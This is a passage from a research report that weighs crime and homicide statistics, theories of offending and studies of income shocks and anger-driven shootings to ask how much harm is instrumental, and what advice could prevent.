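Counting deaths gives more weight to violence. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime collects homicide figures from governments and estimates the missing ones. According to its *Global Study on Homicide* (2023), about 440,000 people a year died by homicide in 2019–2021, compared with 94,000 in armed conflicts and 22,000 in terrorist attacks. Nearly 40% of homicides had some connection to crime, mainly organized crime and gangs. The homicide rate has since fallen slightly, according to the United Nations, to 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024. That works out to roughly 415,000 deaths.

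Whether the 40% is the instrumental share depends on how officials sort the cases. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide*, a guide to the data last updated in July 2026, gives the rules. Its "interpersonal" category covers killings by partners and relatives. It also covers other killings meant to resolve a conflict or punish the victim, if the killing is "not instrumental to the accomplishment of a secondary goal". Quarrels between neighbors, personal revenge and apparently random attacks belong here. A separate category covers killings committed to carry out another crime or avoid detection, such as a robber shooting a witness.

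So far this is close to the distinction between expressive and instrumental harm. But a killing goes into a separate category, for organized crime and gangs, if either the victim or the killer belonged to a gang. If one gang member shoots another in a quarrel over a girlfriend, the death counts as gang-related, although it would count as interpersonal if neither belonged to a gang. Some of the 40% must therefore be expressive. Gangs account for a large part of the 40%, since UNODC attributes around 700,000 deaths in 2015–2021 to organized crime, which is about 100,000 a year, or between a fifth and a quarter of all homicides.

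Some evidence suggests that many gang killings are about business. Muggah (2023), in *Homicide and Organized Crime in Latin America and the Caribbean*, finds that gang-related killings rise and fall much more sharply than killings within families, and tend to increase when several groups compete for the same drug market. In Ecuador, homicides rose by 407% between 2016 and 2022 as gangs fought over cocaine routes. Violent crime is lower in the parts of São Paulo that a single group controls. Personal quarrels alone are unlikely to produce this pattern. But revenge can also escalate quickly once a gang war has begun, and Muggah notes that criminal groups often use handguns to settle disputes. National totals don't separate killings over territory from those committed to avenge a friend.

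The rules can also lead officials to classify an instrumental killing as interpersonal. "Resolving a conflict" is a goal, and sometimes a very material one. In India, disputes over land or property account for 16% of interpersonal murders, and almost 300 such murders in 2019–2021 were about water. A farmer who kills a neighbor to use a well might have left him alone if the village had dug a second one, so the killing is instrumental under the substitution test, however angry the farmer was.

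UNODC's figures for 2021 imply that partners and relatives commit about a fifth of all homicides. They killed 56% of female victims and 11% of male victims that year, and men and boys were 81% of all victims. In 2024 they killed about 50,000 women and girls, or 60% of all women and girls killed intentionally, according to UNODC and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025). Some of these killers were furious and some wanted to stop a woman from leaving, so calling even these killings "expressive" is only a first guess.

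That leaves about 40% of homicides that are neither linked to crime nor committed by partners or relatives. Many of these have no recorded motive. Even Finland, which keeps good crime records, lists roughly half of its homicides as unknown type, according to InDepthNews' *Homicide is a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined*. Elsewhere, courts often never establish what happened. They convict about four people for every ten homicide victims worldwide, and fewer than two in the Americas.

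Adding wars raises the instrumental share, if we assume that the people who start them usually want territory, power or security. Crime-related homicides and conflict deaths together made up about half of all violent deaths in 2019–2021. Adding terrorism deaths would double-count them, because UNODC already counts terrorist killings as homicides. Conflict deaths nearly doubled in 2022, which would push the share higher. This count is generous because it treats every gang killing and every death in war as instrumental, even when a soldier kills a prisoner to avenge a friend. It is also weak evidence of what ordinary people would do with better advice, because a few leaders decide whether to go to war.

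### American killings and their unknown motives

The United States has unusually detailed homicide records because the FBI asks police forces to report the circumstances of each killing. Miethe and Drass (1999), in *Exploring the Social Context of Instrumental and Expressive Homicides*, used the records for 1990–1994. They classed killings connected with robbery, rape or prostitution as instrumental, and those that came out of arguments, brawls and lovers' triangles as expressive. The vast majority of killings involved combinations of offender, victim and situation that were common to both kinds. So if we know only that a young man shot an acquaintance in the street, we usually can't tell whether he wanted the man's money or was angry with him.

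Miethe and Drass studied only killings with a single victim, a single offender and complete records, which excludes most unsolved cases. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Homicide trends in the U.S.* covers all homicides in the same five years. Of nearly 120,000 victims, 20% died in the course of another felony, 35% in arguments, 5% in gang killings and 13% in other circumstances. The circumstances were unknown for the remaining 27%. Among killings with known circumstances, arguments made up 47% and felonies 28%.

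Later figures show a similar balance. In 2005, 46% of killings with known circumstances involved arguments and 23% involved felonies. The Violence Policy Center, which campaigns against gun violence, reports in *National Data* that among Black victims in 2022 whose cases had known circumstances, 81% died in killings unrelated to any other felony. More than half of those killings involved arguments. This fits the economist Jens Ludwig's claim that most American shootings start as arguments.

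But the unknown share has grown from 8% in 1976 to 38% in 2005, and it is about 44% in a more recent FBI table that appears in OpenCrime's *Who Are the Victims?*. The unexplained cases probably differ from the explained ones. It is much easier to work out why a man killed his wife in their kitchen than why somebody shot a stranger and drove off, so robberies and gang killings may well be more common among the unexplained cases. Given Miethe and Drass's result, it is hard to infer the motives in these cases from the victim's age, the weapon or the place.

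If every unexplained killing and every gang killing in 1990–1994 was instrumental, the instrumental share would be 52%. If none of them were, it would be 20%. The same calculation for 2005 gives a range of 15% to 58%. Most American homicides could therefore be instrumental, but only if nearly all the doubtful cases were. Most are more likely to be expressive, though the records don't prove it.

The classification of known cases is uncertain too. In *Deviant Homicide*, Decker (1996) examined 729 killings in St. Louis from 1985 to 1989 using more detailed case descriptions. He found that 28% of killings between intimates had an instrumental motive and 46% of those between people who were not close had an expressive one, whereas researchers had generally assumed that people kill intimates out of passion and strangers for gain. The instrumental killings of intimates included ones over debts,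 failed drug deals and disputed property, and police might well have recorded some of these as arguments.

Killings over debts show why this matters for advice. A man who shoots a friend over 200 dollars is very unlikely to get his money back. He may want to warn other debtors, or he may simply be furious that a friend cheated him. Offering him the 200 dollars beforehand would have prevented a killing meant as a warning only if it also protected his reputation, and might not have prevented a killing done in anger at all. Decker's "instrumental" describes what the quarrel was about, which is useful but inconclusive evidence of what the killer wanted.

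*An Empirical Analysis of Deviant Homicides in Chicago* (Varano and Cancino, 2001) found that killings were more likely to break the expected pattern when gangs were involved. This is another reason not to treat a gang connection as proof of an instrumental motive.

### Weighing crimes by their cost

Counting offenses gives a stolen bicycle the same weight as a rape, and counting deaths leaves out victims who survive. Economists try to avoid both problems by estimating what each crime costs. *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller et al., 2021) estimates that Americans suffered more than 120 million crimes in 2017, at a total cost of 2.6 trillion dollars. About 24 million of the crimes were violent, roughly a fifth of the total, but they accounted for 85% of the cost.

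Only about 620 billion dollars of the total came from monetary losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and stolen property. The other 1.95 trillion was the value that Miller and colleagues put on lost quality of life, including pain, fear and early death. Reasonable people could choose a lower value, which would shrink violent crime's share of the total. But the value would have to be very low for theft to look as bad as violence, because violence also causes much of the monetary cost.

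Nonviolent crime, most of it instrumental, therefore makes up at most 15% of this total. Some of the rest is instrumental too, including most robberies, which count as violent crime. The largest losses in quality of life came from sexual violence, physical assault (which the study groups with robbery) and child maltreatment. Sexual violence is especially hard to classify as instrumental or expressive. Some rapists want to dominate or humiliate the victim, so the harm is the goal. Others want sex with someone who has refused, which they can't get without doing harm.

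Miller and colleagues left out crimes against businesses and most white-collar and corporate crime, all of which would add to the instrumental side. Online fraud gives an idea of the amounts. In 2024, victims told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that they had lost 16.6 billion dollars, which is less than 1% of 2.6 trillion. Even if they reported only a tenth of their losses, the total would be about 6%. Counting all corporate wrongdoing could change the result more, but its size is very uncertain, and a good deal of it harms people as a by-product of making money, as when a company sells a product it knows is unsafe.

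### Deaths that nobody wanted

Crime statistics mostly cover people who meant to do what they did to the victim, but a large amount of serious harm is a by-product of other behavior. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes that involved a drunk driver. Roughly six in ten of the dead were the drunk drivers, which leaves about 5,000 passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. The FBI table that OpenCrime reproduces lists 1,184 killings in the course of another felony and 4,658 in the main category of arguments. Some of the 7,011 unexplained killings would belong in these groups, but drunk drivers clearly kill other people on the same scale as the best-known kinds of murder.

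The World Health Organization estimates that outdoor air pollution caused 4.2 million early deaths in 2019, almost ten times the number of homicides. Some of that pollution is desert dust or wildfire smoke, and people sometimes breathe smoke they produced themselves. But even if other people's activity caused only half of the deaths, that would still be more than four times the number of homicides. The comparison is rough, because murder victims are often young, while air pollution mostly shortens the lives of people who are older or already ill.

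Advice could also do more to reduce drunk driving than pollution. A drunk driver loses little by taking a taxi, but a factory owner who burns cheap coal would have to pay for filters or cleaner fuel, and most of the benefit would go to people downwind. The owner may already know this. The second premise therefore fails for a great deal of pollution, because the less harmful means costs the polluter more. The number of deaths is also much larger than the number of decisions that clearly caused one, since each driver or household adds only a tiny amount to the smoke.

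### The measures compared

In the table, a dagger (†) marks figures that this report classified by type of offense or death. Only Decker's figures are based on a researcher's own judgments of motive. Percentages are rounded.

| Measure | Instrumental | Expressive | By-product | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS: 9.7 million crimes, England and Wales, year to June 2026 | 74%† (theft, fraud) | 10%† (violence) | not covered | 16%† |
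| Tapp and Coen: 19.7 million crimes, US, 2024 | 67%† (theft, robbery) | 28%† (assault) | not covered | 5%† |
| UNODC: homicides worldwide | nearly 40%† (connected to crime) | about 20%† (by partners and relatives) | not covered | about 40%† |
| UNODC: homicides and conflict deaths, 2019–2021 | about half† | about a sixth† | not covered | about a third† |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics: US homicides, 1990–1994 | 20%† (felonies) | 35%† (arguments) | not covered | 45%† (including gangs) |
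| Decker: killings between intimates, St. Louis, 1985–1989 | 28% | no figure | not covered | no figure |
| Decker: killings between people who were not close, St. Louis, 1985–1989 | no figure | 46% | not covered | no figure |
| Miller and colleagues: cost of US crime, 2017 | up to 15%† (nonviolent), plus part of violence | part of violence† | no figure | up to 85%† (violence of all kinds) |
| Drunk driving, US, 2023 | none† | none† | about 5,000 deaths of other people† | |
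| Outdoor air pollution, worldwide, 2019 | none† | none† | up to 4.2 million deaths† | |

By every measure, a nontrivial amount of deliberate harm is instrumental, but not nearly all of it. The highest figure, 74% for England and Wales, falls to half or less once domestic abuse is included. Even in the American homicide records, where arguments are the most common circumstance, robbers and other felons killed about 24,000 people in five years.

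In every homicide count that covers all cases, the share without a clear motive is larger than the gap between the instrumental and expressive shares. Any confident claim that most killings are of one kind therefore depends on a guess about those cases, or on a coding rule such as the one for gangs.

The first premise is therefore fairly safe if it refers to the number of common crimes, but unproven if it refers to deaths or suffering. This is a problem for the argument about advice, because a large drop in theft and fraud could leave most of the cost that Miller and colleagues measured unchanged. Even where the instrumental share is high, the amount of harm advice could prevent depends on how often thieves, robbers and fraudsters have overlooked a better way to get what they want.

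## Strain, opportunity and the calculating offender

Criminologists disagree about how often offenders have overlooked a better way to get what they want. Some think people turn to crime because they have no good alternative. Others think offenders have better options but act before considering them. An advisor would have little to offer people with no good alternative, and those who act before considering their options might never ask for advice.

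### What theories of crime imply for advice

In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of crime as a means to an end. He argued that American culture teaches people to want wealth without giving all of them a legitimate way to get it. He described five responses. Most people conform, accepting both the goal and the approved means. Those he called innovators pursue success by forbidden means, such as fraud or theft. Others keep to the rules after giving up on success, withdraw from society, or rebel and try to establish new goals and rules.

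Merton's innovators do instrumental harm, so his theory supports the first premise of the argument about advice. But it counts against the second premise, that a less harmful means would usually serve the person as well. Merton called the forbidden means "frequently effective", and he thought people resort to them because the legitimate ones are out of reach. If so, an advisor could help only those who wrongly believe they have no legitimate means, or who would accept less.

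*Anomie and Strain* (2003) points out that Merton had two theories and did not always distinguish them. One was about people whose means to success are blocked. The other was about societies that prize success so highly that people no longer feel bound by the rules for achieving it and choose whatever works best. An advisor who compared methods only by their efficiency would share this attitude, and would have to recommend fraud whenever it was the most efficient method.

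Robert Agnew's 1992 general strain theory covers more kinds of pressure. Agnew argued that people experience strain when they fail to reach a goal, lose something they value or suffer bad treatment. Strain makes many of them angry, and crime is one way to cope with the anger. A man who has lost his job may steal to pay the rent, but he may also hit someone because he is furious, although this gets him nothing else he wants. An advisor has no better means to offer him in the second case, but might still prevent the violence by helping him keep the job, or deal with his landlord, before he gets that angry. If Agnew is right, ordinary practical advice could reduce expressive harm even when the advice is not about violence.

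Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson took the motive to offend for granted and asked when people get the chance to act on it. In their 1979 theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target that nobody is guarding. The theory helped explain why American burglary rose in the 1960s even though incomes were rising. More women went out to work, which left more homes empty during the day, and televisions and other valuables became easier to carry.

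Ronald Clarke, a British criminologist, concluded that making crimes slightly harder or riskier to commit could prevent many of them. He and two colleagues found an example in West Germany, where police began fining motorcyclists without helmets in 1980. Motorcycle thefts fell by almost two thirds over the next six years, apparently because few people who came across a tempting motorcycle had a helmet with them. A person who steals on impulse like this is unlikely to ask for advice first. Owners have more reason to ask, and an advisor could tell them how to protect their property, though it could also tell a thief which locks are weak.

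In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that offenders are under no special pressure. They thought that quick and easy gains tempt everyone, and that offenders differ mainly in having little self-control, which they blamed on upbringing and believed changes little after childhood. They also held that most crimes bring small rewards and serious long-term consequences, so most offenders would be better off obeying the law. If they are right, the second premise is often true, but the fourth, that people would ask for advice in time and follow it, looks doubtful. Someone who wants money tonight has little interest in an apprenticeship that will pay well in three years.

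### Becker's calculation

The economist Gary Becker thought that offenders needed no theory of their own. In 1968 he proposed that people choose crimes much as they choose jobs or investments, by comparing what they expect to gain and lose. Economists could therefore "dispense with special theories of anomie, psychological inadequacies, or inheritance of special traits". Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, gives Becker's formula as

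E[U] = P × U(Y − f) + (1 − P) × U(Y)

- *E[U]* is the expected utility of the offense: how good the person expects it to be for them, averaged over getting caught and getting away with it.
- *P* is the person's own estimate of the chance that the authorities will catch and convict them.
- *Y* is what they gain, in money and in "psychic" benefits such as excitement or revenge, which the formula converts into money.
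- *f* is the punishment, expressed as the sum of money whose loss would be equally bad.
- *U* is a function that turns an amount of money into how much the person values it.

The person commits the offense if E[U] is above zero.

Suppose a young man could steal a car and sell it for 1,500 dollars. He would find a conviction as bad as losing 10,000 dollars, and he values every dollar equally, so U(Y) is Y. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft is worth 0.1 × (1,500 − 10,000) + 0.9 × 1,500 = 500 dollars to him, and he steals the car. If he thinks the chance is 45%, the theft is worth minus 3,000 dollars, and he doesn't steal it. He is indifferent at 15%.

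An advisor could change this decision in several ways. If the true chance of conviction is 10% and he believes it is 45%, correcting his estimate would lead him to steal the car. But he may have forgotten that a criminal record will make it harder to find work. If this raises the true cost of a conviction to 20,000 dollars, he can expect to lose 500 dollars from the theft even at 10%, and someone who knew all the facts would not steal. The advisor could also tell him about a legal job that pays 600 dollars for the same evening. If he can't do both, the job is better than the theft even without the added cost of a record, when he would expect to gain 500 dollars from stealing.

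Becker's model doesn't settle whether most harm is instrumental, because Y, the offender's gain from a crime, can include the pleasure of hurting someone. It also doesn't clearly predict how extra money affects crime. In many versions that Eide surveys, extra income from elsewhere leads people to commit more crime, because a fine hurts a richer person less, which makes them more willing to take risks. If people value every dollar equally, extra income has no effect. *Does Emergency Financial Assistance Reduce Crime?* (Palmer, Phillips and Sullivan, 2018) starts from a different standard model, in which crime is a kind of work and people with more money do less of it. Because these predictions conflict, answering the question requires evidence of what people do when their circumstances change.

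### What people believe about punishment

In Becker's formula, P is a belief, and it can be badly wrong. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, used a national survey that asked young Americans how likely they were to be arrested if they stole a car. On average, young white men said 64%, young Hispanic men 54% and young black men 52%. After adjusting for thefts that victims never report, Lochner put the actual arrest rate for car theft at about 10%. Young men who had stolen a car estimated about 40% to 50%, which was still several times the actual rate.

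Lochner also found that young men who thought they were more likely to be arrested later committed less crime, so telling the true odds to those who overestimate them could lead to more crime.

However, Lochner suggests that some of them may have taken the question to mean the chance that someone who steals cars, perhaps repeatedly, will ever be arrested. If each theft carries an independent 10% risk, a person who steals ten cars has a 65% chance of at least one arrest, which is close to what the young white men said. An advisor can therefore truthfully say that a thief will probably get away with one theft but will probably be caught eventually if he keeps stealing.

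People also know little about how punishment varies from place to place. In *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties about homicide, robbery, assault and burglary. They compared how certain, severe and swift residents believed punishment was in their county with how certain, severe and swift it actually was. They found no significant link in 17 of 20 comparisons, and one of the other three went in the wrong direction. Offenders and non-offenders also differed little in how risky they thought crime was, according to *Gary Kleck*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study. This differs from Lochner's result, perhaps because Lochner asked young men about their own chance of arrest, while Kleck and colleagues asked adults about punishment in their county.

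Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, criticizes economists in particular for assuming that beliefs follow actual punishment. But ordinary residents may be the wrong people to ask, since most will never consider a robbery. Apel (2013), in a review titled *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that the average citizen has a fair idea of which penalties the law allows but is poor at estimating how likely and how large they are in practice. Young people and offenders do better with offenses they know well, such as drinking and marijuana use. In a second review, Apel (2022) adds that people notice changes in enforcement, especially when the changes concern something they do themselves.

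Offenders learn their risk of arrest mainly from experience. *Risk Perceptions Among Serious Offenders* (1992) reports that 1,046 convicted men interviewed in Nebraska judged the risk for each crime by how often the police had arrested them for it, relative to how often they had committed it. Lochner found that young men in general also raised their estimates after an arrest and lowered them after committing crimes without getting arrested. But each arrest raises serious young offenders' estimates by only about 5% on average, according to Reclaiming Futures' *Deterrence*.

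An advisor who quotes general statistics would be asking offenders to trust them over this experience. Lochner found that neither county arrest rates nor neighborhood conditions explained much of the variation in young men's beliefs. A man who has stolen twenty cars without an arrest may reasonably think he is better at it than average. He may also have been lucky, in which case he has underestimated the risk. An advisor could usefully tell him so, but he is less likely to believe the advisor the longer he has gone without an arrest.

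Even an accurate belief about risk may not matter at the moment of acting. Apel (2013) reports that intoxication, arousal and the presence of friends can strongly change how risky an offense seems. But when offenders choose between crimes, their choices partly fit Becker's model. *Perceived arrest risk, psychic rewards, and offense specialization* reports that serious offenders favored crimes they found less risky and more rewarding in themselves. Legal work might replace the money from such crimes but not the excitement.

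### When people lose or gain money

One can test the second premise by looking at what people do when their alternatives get worse or better. In the United States, Supplemental Security Income (SSI) provides cash to disabled people on low incomes. A welfare reform required officials to review the eligibility of recipients who turned 18 after August 22, 1996, under stricter adult criteria. Almost everyone who had turned 18 earlier kept the benefit without a review. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022), in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, compared young people with birthdays just before and just after that date, and followed them for two decades. At first, those who lost SSI received nearly $10,000 a year less in benefits than those who kept it.

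Losing the benefit raised the number of charges for crimes that bring in money by 60%, from 0.63 to 1.0 per person. These crimes include prostitution and drug dealing, which do not always harm anyone in the sense used in this report. Theft charges rose by about 90%. Among women, fraud and forgery charges more than doubled, and prostitution charges rose more than fivefold. Charges for all other offenses rose by only 10%, which could have been chance.

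Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found no clear effect on violence other than robbery. Violent charges rose from 0.38 to 0.46 per person, again within the margin of error, and the rise came from men who also had charges for income-generating crimes. Some of these men may have assaulted someone during a burglary. The result is only weak evidence that losing money leaves violence unchanged, because the margin of error includes a rise of more than 50%.

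This is some of the best evidence that much theft and fraud is instrumental, since more people stole when they had less money from elsewhere. Losing SSI raised the share of young people who earned at least $15,000 in a typical year by 4.4 percentage points, but it raised the share ever charged with an income-generating crime by 9.3 points, so more of them evidently turned to crime than to steady work. Most did neither, and about two thirds of those who lost the benefit were never charged with such a crime.

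Crime was not obviously a good choice for those who committed it. The chance of being in prison at some point in a given year rose from 4.7% to 7.6%. The effects lasted two decades, even though many people in the comparison group also left SSI over time and the difference in benefits shrank. One explanation is that early convictions made it harder to find legal work later. An advisor could have warned an 18-year-old of this, but the warning would have had to come before the first arrest, and the advisor would have needed to suggest another way to pay the rent.

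Palmer, Phillips and Sullivan studied emergency financial help for Chicago residents at risk of losing their homes. Residents can call a hotline, which checks whether they are eligible for help with rent, deposits or bills and refers them to a charity or agency that has funds. The funds run out unpredictably, and only about half of 8,655 eligible callers happened to call when money was available. The agencies typically paid no more than $1,500, directly to the landlord or utility company.

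Within a year, callers with access to funds were 51% less likely to have been arrested for a violent crime than one would expect from the other callers. This is a drop of only 0.87 percentage points, because few callers in either group were arrested for violence. Nearly all of the drop was among single people, and most of it was in arrests for simple battery, a minor form of assault. Arrests for property crime did not fall, and they later rose among heads of families, mainly because of shoplifting.

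One would expect the reverse if people mainly responded to money by stealing less. Palmer and colleagues suggest that stable housing kept single people out of situations where fights break out, and they found fewer outdoor arrests for trespassing and similar offenses common among homeless people. They also mention stress, which they could not test. Both explanations fit Agnew's idea that relieving strain can prevent even violence that would have brought no income.

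Shoplifting began to rise about a year after the call, and rose most among families who had received help with the deposit on a new home. Palmer and colleagues think that some of these families took on leases they could not afford and started stealing when the leases came up for renewal. If they are right, an advisor who helped families plan for the next year's rent might have prevented some of the thefts. The fall in violence over the first year remains statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of crime at once, but the fall over two or three years does not.

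Other studies show that it is hard to predict which crimes will respond. In a randomized trial, a summer jobs program for Chicago high school students reduced arrests for violent crime by 43% over 16 months, according to PsyPost's *Chicago summer jobs program for high school students dramatically reduces youth violence* (2014). But in randomized studies in the 1970s, giving released prisoners benefits did not reliably reduce reoffending, and some researchers concluded that the benefits had increased it by discouraging work.

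The timing of income matters as well as the amount. Palmer and colleagues cite Fritz Foley's finding that in cities that pay welfare benefits at the start of the month, property crime falls after the payment and rises again as the money runs out. They also cite Jillian Carr and Analisa Packham's finding that spreading food benefits across the month can reduce theft. Recipients got no more in total, so some of the thefts had come from a timing problem like the shop owner's. Budgeting advice might help, though people who run short every month may find it hard to save anything for the last week.

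### What crime pays

Whether an offender has a better legal option depends partly on how much crime pays. *Money from Crime*, a 1990 study by Peter Reuter, Robert MacCoun and Patrick Murphy, estimated that street dealers in Washington, D.C., made about 30 dollars an hour selling drugs, compared with about 7 dollars in their legal jobs. Many did both because selling drugs was profitable for only a few hours a week. Learning about another 7-dollar job would give such a dealer little reason to stop.

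Steven Levitt and Sudhir Venkatesh (2000) analyzed the accounts of a drug-selling gang and found that its members earned only slightly more on average than they could have earned legally. This extra pay was too small to make up for the risk of injury, death or prison. A few leaders earned far more than the people selling on the street, who seemed to stay largely because they hoped to be promoted. If they overestimated their chances of promotion, an advisor could correct that mistake. But Levitt and Venkatesh doubted that money alone explained why people joined.

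Bank robbery also pays less than one might think. Barry Reilly, Neil Rickman and Robert Witt (2012) found that British bank robbers took about £12,700 per person per raid, including the roughly one-third of raids that brought in nothing. This was about half the average full-time annual salary, and a robber who repeated it every six months would probably not stay free for long. It would be foolish to give up a steady job for that, but someone who can't get a job would be comparing it with a much lower income.

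A decent legal job is a better option than many common crimes once the risk of prison is counted, but occasional low-paid work may not be. Eide similarly points out that crime has a low opportunity cost for people with low wages, because they give up little by spending time on it. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith's data fit this, since some young people with steady jobs had one criminal charge but almost none had several.

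### Whether blocked offenders turn to other crimes

If offenders needed a particular sum of money and had no legal way to get it, stopping one crime should lead them to commit another, which criminologists call *displacement*. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting or surveillance. Many evaluators had checked for several kinds of displacement, such as crime moving to another street or time of day.

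The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports signs that prevention measures had displaced crime in 26% of all checks. The share was the same in the 140 checks for whether offenders had switched to a different type of offense. About as often (27%), crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison, less crime tended to move to nearby areas than was prevented.

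For example, stricter identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud, and researchers found no sign of a rise in the crimes they thought fraudsters might commit instead. Some fraudsters may have found the money elsewhere, but many probably never needed that particular sum and took it because it was easy to take. This is encouraging for the argument about advice, because it suggests that a small change in incentives can be enough to stop them. However, the Swedish banks achieved this by making fraud harder to commit, and an advisor can only change what fraudsters think.

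The 26% figure may also be too low. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that researchers can miss displacement if offenders move to another area or switch to crimes that often go unrecorded, such as shoplifting or online fraud. It also says that offenders who want money are more likely to look for another target than those acting on emotion, whose motives depend more on the situation. So displacement should be most common for the most clearly instrumental harm.

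Displacement is uncommon partly because offenders often don't know how to commit other crimes. A burglar who can't get past a new alarm has to learn new skills before he can defraud people online. An advisor willing to teach him would remove this obstacle and reduce the alarm's benefit.

### Missing options and unknown options

Deshpande and Mueller-Smith retell the story of Crystal, a young woman in Matthew Desmond's book *Evicted* who lost her SSI as an adult and began selling sex because she didn't know what else to do. Advice could have helped her only if there was a better option that nobody had told her about, and she may not have had one.

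People in her position who lose SSI at 18 can reapply as adults, and some presumably qualify without realizing it. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) tested how much such information matters among older people in Pennsylvania who seemed eligible for food assistance but were not receiving it. Within nine months, 6% of those who heard nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who were told by letter that they probably qualified and 18% of those who also got help applying. Most people did not enroll even with help. Because pensioners commit very little crime, the experiment can't show how many thefts such letters would prevent.

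The Chicago hotline is a better test of what happens when people already know where to ask. Everyone in the comparison had called the hotline and was eligible. When it had no funds for callers, the hotline referred them to other support services. The two groups differed mainly in whether money was available that day, so the fall in violent arrests was due to money rather than advice.

The later history of the young people who lost SSI also suggests that many lacked options. During the Great Recession and the years after, about a third of the effect on income-generating charges came from people who had held legal jobs and had no earlier criminal charges. They already knew how to find and do legal work. An advisor could have helped some of them apply for benefits or search more widely for a job, but not all of them, because so many other people were also looking for work.

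The same problem arises with emergency aid. An advisor who told every struggling tenant in Chicago about the hotline would have helped some people who had never heard of it. But the agencies behind it could already help only about half of eligible callers. Without more money, paying a new caller's rent would often have meant turning away someone who needed the help just as badly.

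## Violence in the heat of an argument

Many American killings have little to do with money. In June 2023, a woman at a fast-food counter in Chicago asked for a special order, not knowing that the restaurant discouraged them. The man behind her in line grew angry at the delay. They argued, and he threatened to knock her out if she said one more thing, then punched her in the head. She had texted her 14-year-old son to come in from the car, and he reached the doorway and saw a second punch. The boy shot the man in the back with a revolver and followed him outside, still firing. The man died in the street.

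Gladwell (2025), in *What We Get Wrong About Violent Crime*, retells this case from *Unforgiving Places* (2025) by Jens Ludwig, an economist who directs the University of Chicago Crime Lab. Ludwig argues that most American shootings also grow out of arguments, and that the shooter decides within about ten minutes, with little thought, and often regrets it. He thinks Becker's account of crime as a calculation fits theft and burglary, but not most gun violence.

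If Ludwig is right, many shootings are mistakes by the shooter's own standards. An advisor might hope to change decisions like these, but the shooter would have very little time to ask for advice.

### How many shootings start as arguments

Ludwig told the Hoover Institution (2025) that about 80% of shootings in Chicago are altercations or retaliation for an earlier one. He puts the national share at 60% to 70%. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Ludwig recounts that the law professor Franklin Zimring went through the Chicago police files on homicides in 1967 and traced 80% to arguments.

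The book also cites an analysis of twenty years of FBI data that classed 77% of murders as expressive and 23% as instrumental. Arguments account for only about 46% of killings with known circumstances in FBI records, so the analysis must have counted many other circumstances as expressive.

Ludwig finds further support in the timing of shootings. Ethics Unwrapped's *Behavioral Science, Gun Violence, and Unforgiving Places* quotes his book's observation that Chicago has about twice as many shootings at weekends as during the week, and twice as many in June as in January. People run into each other more on Saturdays, but they don't become more wicked or much poorer. This evidence is only suggestive, because someone hunting a rival would also find him more easily on a warm evening.

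Violence during an argument can be instrumental rather than expressive. The boy in the restaurant probably wanted the beating to stop, and might not have fired if a guard had already pulled the man away. By the substitution test, his first shot could well have been instrumental. The shots in the street are harder to explain that way.

### Why people decide differently when angry

Ludwig borrows a distinction between two kinds of thinking from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *System 2* is slow, deliberate and tiring. *System 1* is fast and automatic, and handles routine situations well enough that people don't have to think about them. But it makes predictable errors, such as taking things personally, seeing only two options and imagining the worst.

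On Ludwig's reading, the man in the restaurant assumed that everyone knew about special orders, and concluded that the woman was holding him up on purpose. She knew that she meant no harm and assumed that he knew it too, so she couldn't see why he was angry. A regular customer could have cleared up the misunderstanding in a sentence. Ludwig is partly guessing at what they thought, but the guess is plausible.

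Behavioral economists describe another problem, *present bias*, which is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. One can add it to a calculation like Becker's:

V = B − β × C

- *V* is how good the act seems at the moment of deciding.
- *B* is what the person gains at once, including the satisfaction of hitting back.
- *C* is what they expect it to cost them later.
- *β* is the weight they give to later events, between 0 (none) and 1 (as much as to the present).

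Suppose hitting someone is worth 100 dollars to a man right now, and he expects it to cost him 150 dollars later in fines and lost work. If β is 0.5, he gives anything in the future half weight, so hitting is worth 100 − 0.5 × 150 = 25 dollars to him, and he does it. The day before, both the satisfaction and the cost would have been in the future, so hitting would have been worth 0.5 × (100 − 150) = −25 dollars, and he would have said that he didn't want to hit anyone. The later cost would have to exceed 200 dollars to stop him in the moment, which is one reason threats of punishment may work badly in a quarrel.

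Anger also temporarily raises B. People tend to underestimate while calm how much they will want to hit back when angry, and once angry, they find it hard to imagine that they will soon care less. The economist George Loewenstein called this the *hot-cold empathy gap*.

The right advice depends on which of these problems a person has. Someone who has misread an insult needs another explanation of it, but a person who has read it correctly and cares only about the next minute may throw a punch even if he knows every relevant fact.

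The evidence that shooters regret what they did is thin. A staff member at Chicago's juvenile detention center told Ludwig and his colleagues that about 80% of the young people there would not be inside if they could have ten minutes of their lives back. This is one person's impression, and people in detention have a reason to regret whatever got them there. Someone who shot a rival and got away with it might not regret it.

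### Practicing a slower response

Better evidence for Ludwig's view comes from programs based on *cognitive behavioral therapy*, which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. In Becoming a Man, a program in Chicago schools, boys skip a class once a week to meet in a small group with a counselor. In the first exercise, one boy holds a ball and another has 30 seconds to get it from him. Almost all the boys use force. When the counselor asks why they didn't ask for the ball, they tend to answer that the other boy would have refused or thought less of them. The other boy usually says he would have handed it over.

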